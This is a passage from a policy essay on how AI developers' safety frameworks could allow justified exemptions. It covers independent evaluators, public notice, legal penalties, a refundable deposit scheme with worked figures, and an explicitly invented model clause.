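METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This is a respectable reason, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make a race worse, but the redactions leave readers trusting METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that they made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report, and suggested that Congress should obtain the full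 version.

The embedded team has better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get access similar to that of employees, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR researchers now have company laptops and desks. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, reports that Anthropic can still redact information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

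For an escape clause, having an evaluator present early may matter more than the publication terms. In the hypothetical biology case, an embedded evaluator could have read the biologists' messages before anyone decided to ask for an exemption, and could have seen whether managers kept sending the test back. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place in large banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its examiners, Anthropic can end METR's access.

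### Public notice

The Bank of England must explain in an open letter why inflation has missed its target. Developers' announcements are less dependable. Zhu found that when developers described their own policy changes, they often failed to identify clearly which ones weakened the policy.

Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also preserves the original wording of old goals, so readers can compare the results with the promises. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. The company completed it in October, before the January 2027 deadline.

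Anthropic disclosed in a share-listing document on November 10 that it had met its AI research threshold. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A proper notice would appear in one expected place on the day the developer invokes the escape clause, and would name the promised safeguard that the developer lacks.

### What the law charges for a departure

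Two sets of legal rules now apply to developers' frameworks, and New York will add a third in January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| If a developer amends its framework | It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Similar to California | It must record how and why, and send the new text to the EU's AI Office within five working days |
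| If it departs without amending | It breaks the law | It breaks the law | The Commission can act if it also breaches the AI Act |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 turns a large developer's voluntary framework into a legal duty by requiring the developer to comply with what it has published. It also bans materially false statements about that compliance and protects employees who report serious dangers. But the developer can change the framework without anyone's approval and has up to 30 days afterwards to justify the change. A company can therefore be fined for breaking a strict promise, but it can avoid the fine by removing the promise first and explaining why.

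The fines are also small. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated the lower fines in the table, and the ban was removed. A $1 million fine is a third of one percent of the gain from a launch worth $300 million.

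The EU's maximum fine is much higher. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million, though if it thinks it has only a 10% chance of paying that amount, the expected fine is $60 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree not to proceed while they judge a systemic risk unacceptable.

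There is little enforcement to learn from, because New York's law has not taken effect and the Commission has had the power to fine for only four months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general announced no action at the time. Penalties for breach also give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because vague wording is a good defence.

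### A deposit that an honest developer gets back

Suppose that launching early is worth $300 million to a developer, and that a reviewer wrongly approves one unjustified request in five. An unjustified request then has an expected value of

0.2 × $300 million = $60 million

so asking has to cost the developer more than $60 million. A flat fee of that size would work, but an honest developer would have to pay it too.

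A deposit that the developer loses only if the reviewer rejects the request is cheaper for the honest. Call the chance of a wrong approval q, the gain from launching G and the deposit B. An unjustified request doesn't pay if

qG < (1 − q)B

which here means a deposit above $75 million. If the reviewer approves nine in ten justified requests, an honest developer can expect to lose a tenth of the deposit, or $7.5 million, instead of $60 million.

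| Chance of a wrong approval | Flat fee must exceed | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15 million | $16 million |
| 20% | $60 million | $75 million |
| 50% | $150 million | $300 million |

Better reviewing saves a lot of money. If the reviewer approves only half of the justified requests and half of the unjustified ones, honest and dishonest developers have the same chance of approval, so any price that deters dishonest developers will also deter honest ones with the same amount to gain.

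Making the developer wait for the decision doesn't solve the problem. If it would have had to wait for its safeguards anyway, the review adds no delay, and the developer still loses nothing by asking.

Mining regulators have used deposits for decades. Under a 1977 American law, a coal company must post a bond large enough for the state to restore the land if the company doesn't, and gets the money back in stages as it does the work. Some states let big companies "self-bond", which means promising to pay without setting money aside. Several of the largest, including Peabody Energy and Arch Coal, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with self-bonds outstanding. Oil companies benefited instead from a minimum bond for drilling on a federal lease that was still $10,000 in 2023, the same as in 1960.

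A safety bond for AI, which remains untried, would therefore require the developer to deposit money with a third party, in an amount that grows with the value of a launch. The reviewer shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, since it would then profit from rejections, but a public fund could. The fund would have its own reason to enforce the agreement, as the army does with a recruit, and the developer would need the fund's consent to change the terms.

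### What stays in force, and until when

A developer that proves it needs one exemption should stay bound in every other respect. New Zealand's agreement excused only the direct effect of a shock. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival whose conduct triggers its exception, but that promise would be easy to keep if the rival were careless. A fixed minimum is safer. Anthropic has one for its lowest biological threshold, where it has promised to keep protections at least as strong as those of May 2025.

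If a company exempts itself from a commitment because of a false alarm about a rival, an expiry date on the exemption helps keep both companies from abandoning restraint permanently. The EU now puts an expiry date on its general escape clause, but no AI developer has written an exemption that expires automatically.

A developer that departs from its commitment should return to the original safeguards, as Britain returned to the original price of gold. This also limits what the developer can do in the meantime, because it can't recall published weights, and a model that many businesses depend on is hard to withdraw. If the developer is to be able to return, the exemption has to begin with a few customers.

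### An illustrative clause

The following draft is invented. It applies to the developer in the earlier example, which promised not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until outside experts had failed to extract that guidance.

> **Illustrative clause**
>
> 1. The developer may release a model above the biology threshold before its safeguards are ready only if (a) the test that placed it there was invalid, or (b) anyone can already download an equally capable model. Lost revenue, contracts and rivals' launch plans are not grounds.
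> 2. The safety officer must make the request, and the board and the trustees must approve it.
> 3. An outside reviewer receives the model, the test and the training data, and decides within 30 days. If the reviewer can't tell whether the claimed ground exists, the request fails.
> 4. The developer publishes the request on the day it makes it, and the reviewer publishes the decision.
> 5. The developer pays for the review and deposits $100 million with a public fund, which keeps the money if the request fails.
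> 6. All existing safeguards stay in force. Only vetted customers may use the model, and the developer may not publish its weights.
> 7. The exemption ends after 90 days. Renewal requires a new request.
> 8. When the exemption ends, the developer must have the original safeguards in place, show on a valid test that the model is below the threshold, or withdraw the model. Any weakening of the promise or of this clause takes effect only after twelve months and with the fund's consent.

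In the justified case, the model crosses the threshold on May 1, and on May 8 the company reports that the test questions had leaked into the training data. The reviewer searches the data and finds most of the questions. It then gives the model new questions of the same difficulty, and the score drops sharply. On June 5 the reviewer confirms that the original test was invalid and returns the deposit. Vetted customers get the model four days after the planned launch. The company has until early September to run a valid test, and if the model is below the threshold, the company can sell it normally.

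The unjustified case begins with the large June contracts. After several attempts, the biology team finds three ambiguous questions, and managers want to ask for an exemption. The request has a one in five chance of approval, so its expected value is 0.2 × $300 million − 0.8 × $100 million, or −$20 million, and a company that follows this calculation waits until September. If the launch were worth $600 million, the expected value would be $40 million and the company would ask. The reviewer would then remove the three questions, find that the model was still above the threshold and reject the request, except in the one in five cases where it wrongly approves.

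Ground (b) raises a different difficulty. A reviewer can easily confirm that a rival's model is online, but nobody can take it offline, so the exemption would keep expiring while the reason for it remained. The developer would have to renew it about four times during the twelve-month wait for a permanent amendment. Renewing is tedious, but the developer gets its deposit back each time, and the public has a year to object.

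### Whether anyone would use it

A clause that is embarrassing to use may go unused when it is needed. This happened to the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks short of cash. Olivier Armantier and colleagues (2015) found that in 2007 and 2008 banks were willing to pay about 0.4 percentage points more on average to borrow elsewhere, because using the window suggested they were in trouble. An honest developer with a faulty test might prefer to wait until September rather than announce that its model had crossed a biological weapons threshold.

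That is tolerable for a single release, because the developer loses three months, while the opposite mistake could be irreversible. The bigger worry is that the company would avoid the clause by writing vaguer thresholds or amending the promise. The eighth paragraph makes amendment slow, and the board cannot delete that paragraph without the fund's consent, but nothing in the draft prevents vague thresholds. Few companies would volunteer to put $100 million at risk, so a legislature would probably have to require the deposit, or at least offer something in return.

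### Whether the reviewer can be trusted

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic socially, and dependent on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. This is a serious objection, though METR did contradict its host's public account of the August figures.

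There is good evidence that the terms of an auditor's job affect its honesty. In Gujarat, India, factories traditionally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. AI regulators could copy all three measures, although far fewer people are qualified to audit an AI developer than to audit a factory's emissions.

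A second reviewer would also reduce wrongful approvals. If two reviewers each wrongly approve 20% of unjustified requests, and their errors are independent, both will approve only 4%, and the deposit could fall to about $13 million. But both would approve only 81% of justified requests, compared with 90% for one reviewer. Two reviewers who share an office, a set of friends and the same redacted data won't make independent errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

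### Whether there is anything to verify

Cotra (2026), writing as an insider at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make the kind of standard claims about risk that a reviewer could confirm or refute. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

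The objection is strongest against clauses that require a reviewer to decide whether a model is safe. The illustrative clause avoids that question where possible. A reviewer can determine whether test questions appear in the training data even if nobody knows how dangerous the model is. The replacement test is harder, because someone still has to decide what score would indicate that the model could help a novice build a weapon.

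Some thresholds are easier to measure than others. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to convert the leading developers' thresholds into common minimum standards that outsiders could audit. They found too little evidence to support a number for biological risk. They did propose a standard for automated AI research, based on the observed rate of progress, and thought it already covered the wording of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds.

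A number doesn't guarantee a clear answer, as METR found with 1.97, but an outside reviewer could at least apply the same method to every company. Under a clause that makes doubtful requests fail, a developer would then have to wait whenever the uncertainty range of its estimate included the threshold. Some of these delays would prove unnecessary, but the developer could shorten them by releasing better evidence. That is a more useful incentive than it has now, when uncertainty about a threshold usually lets it proceed.
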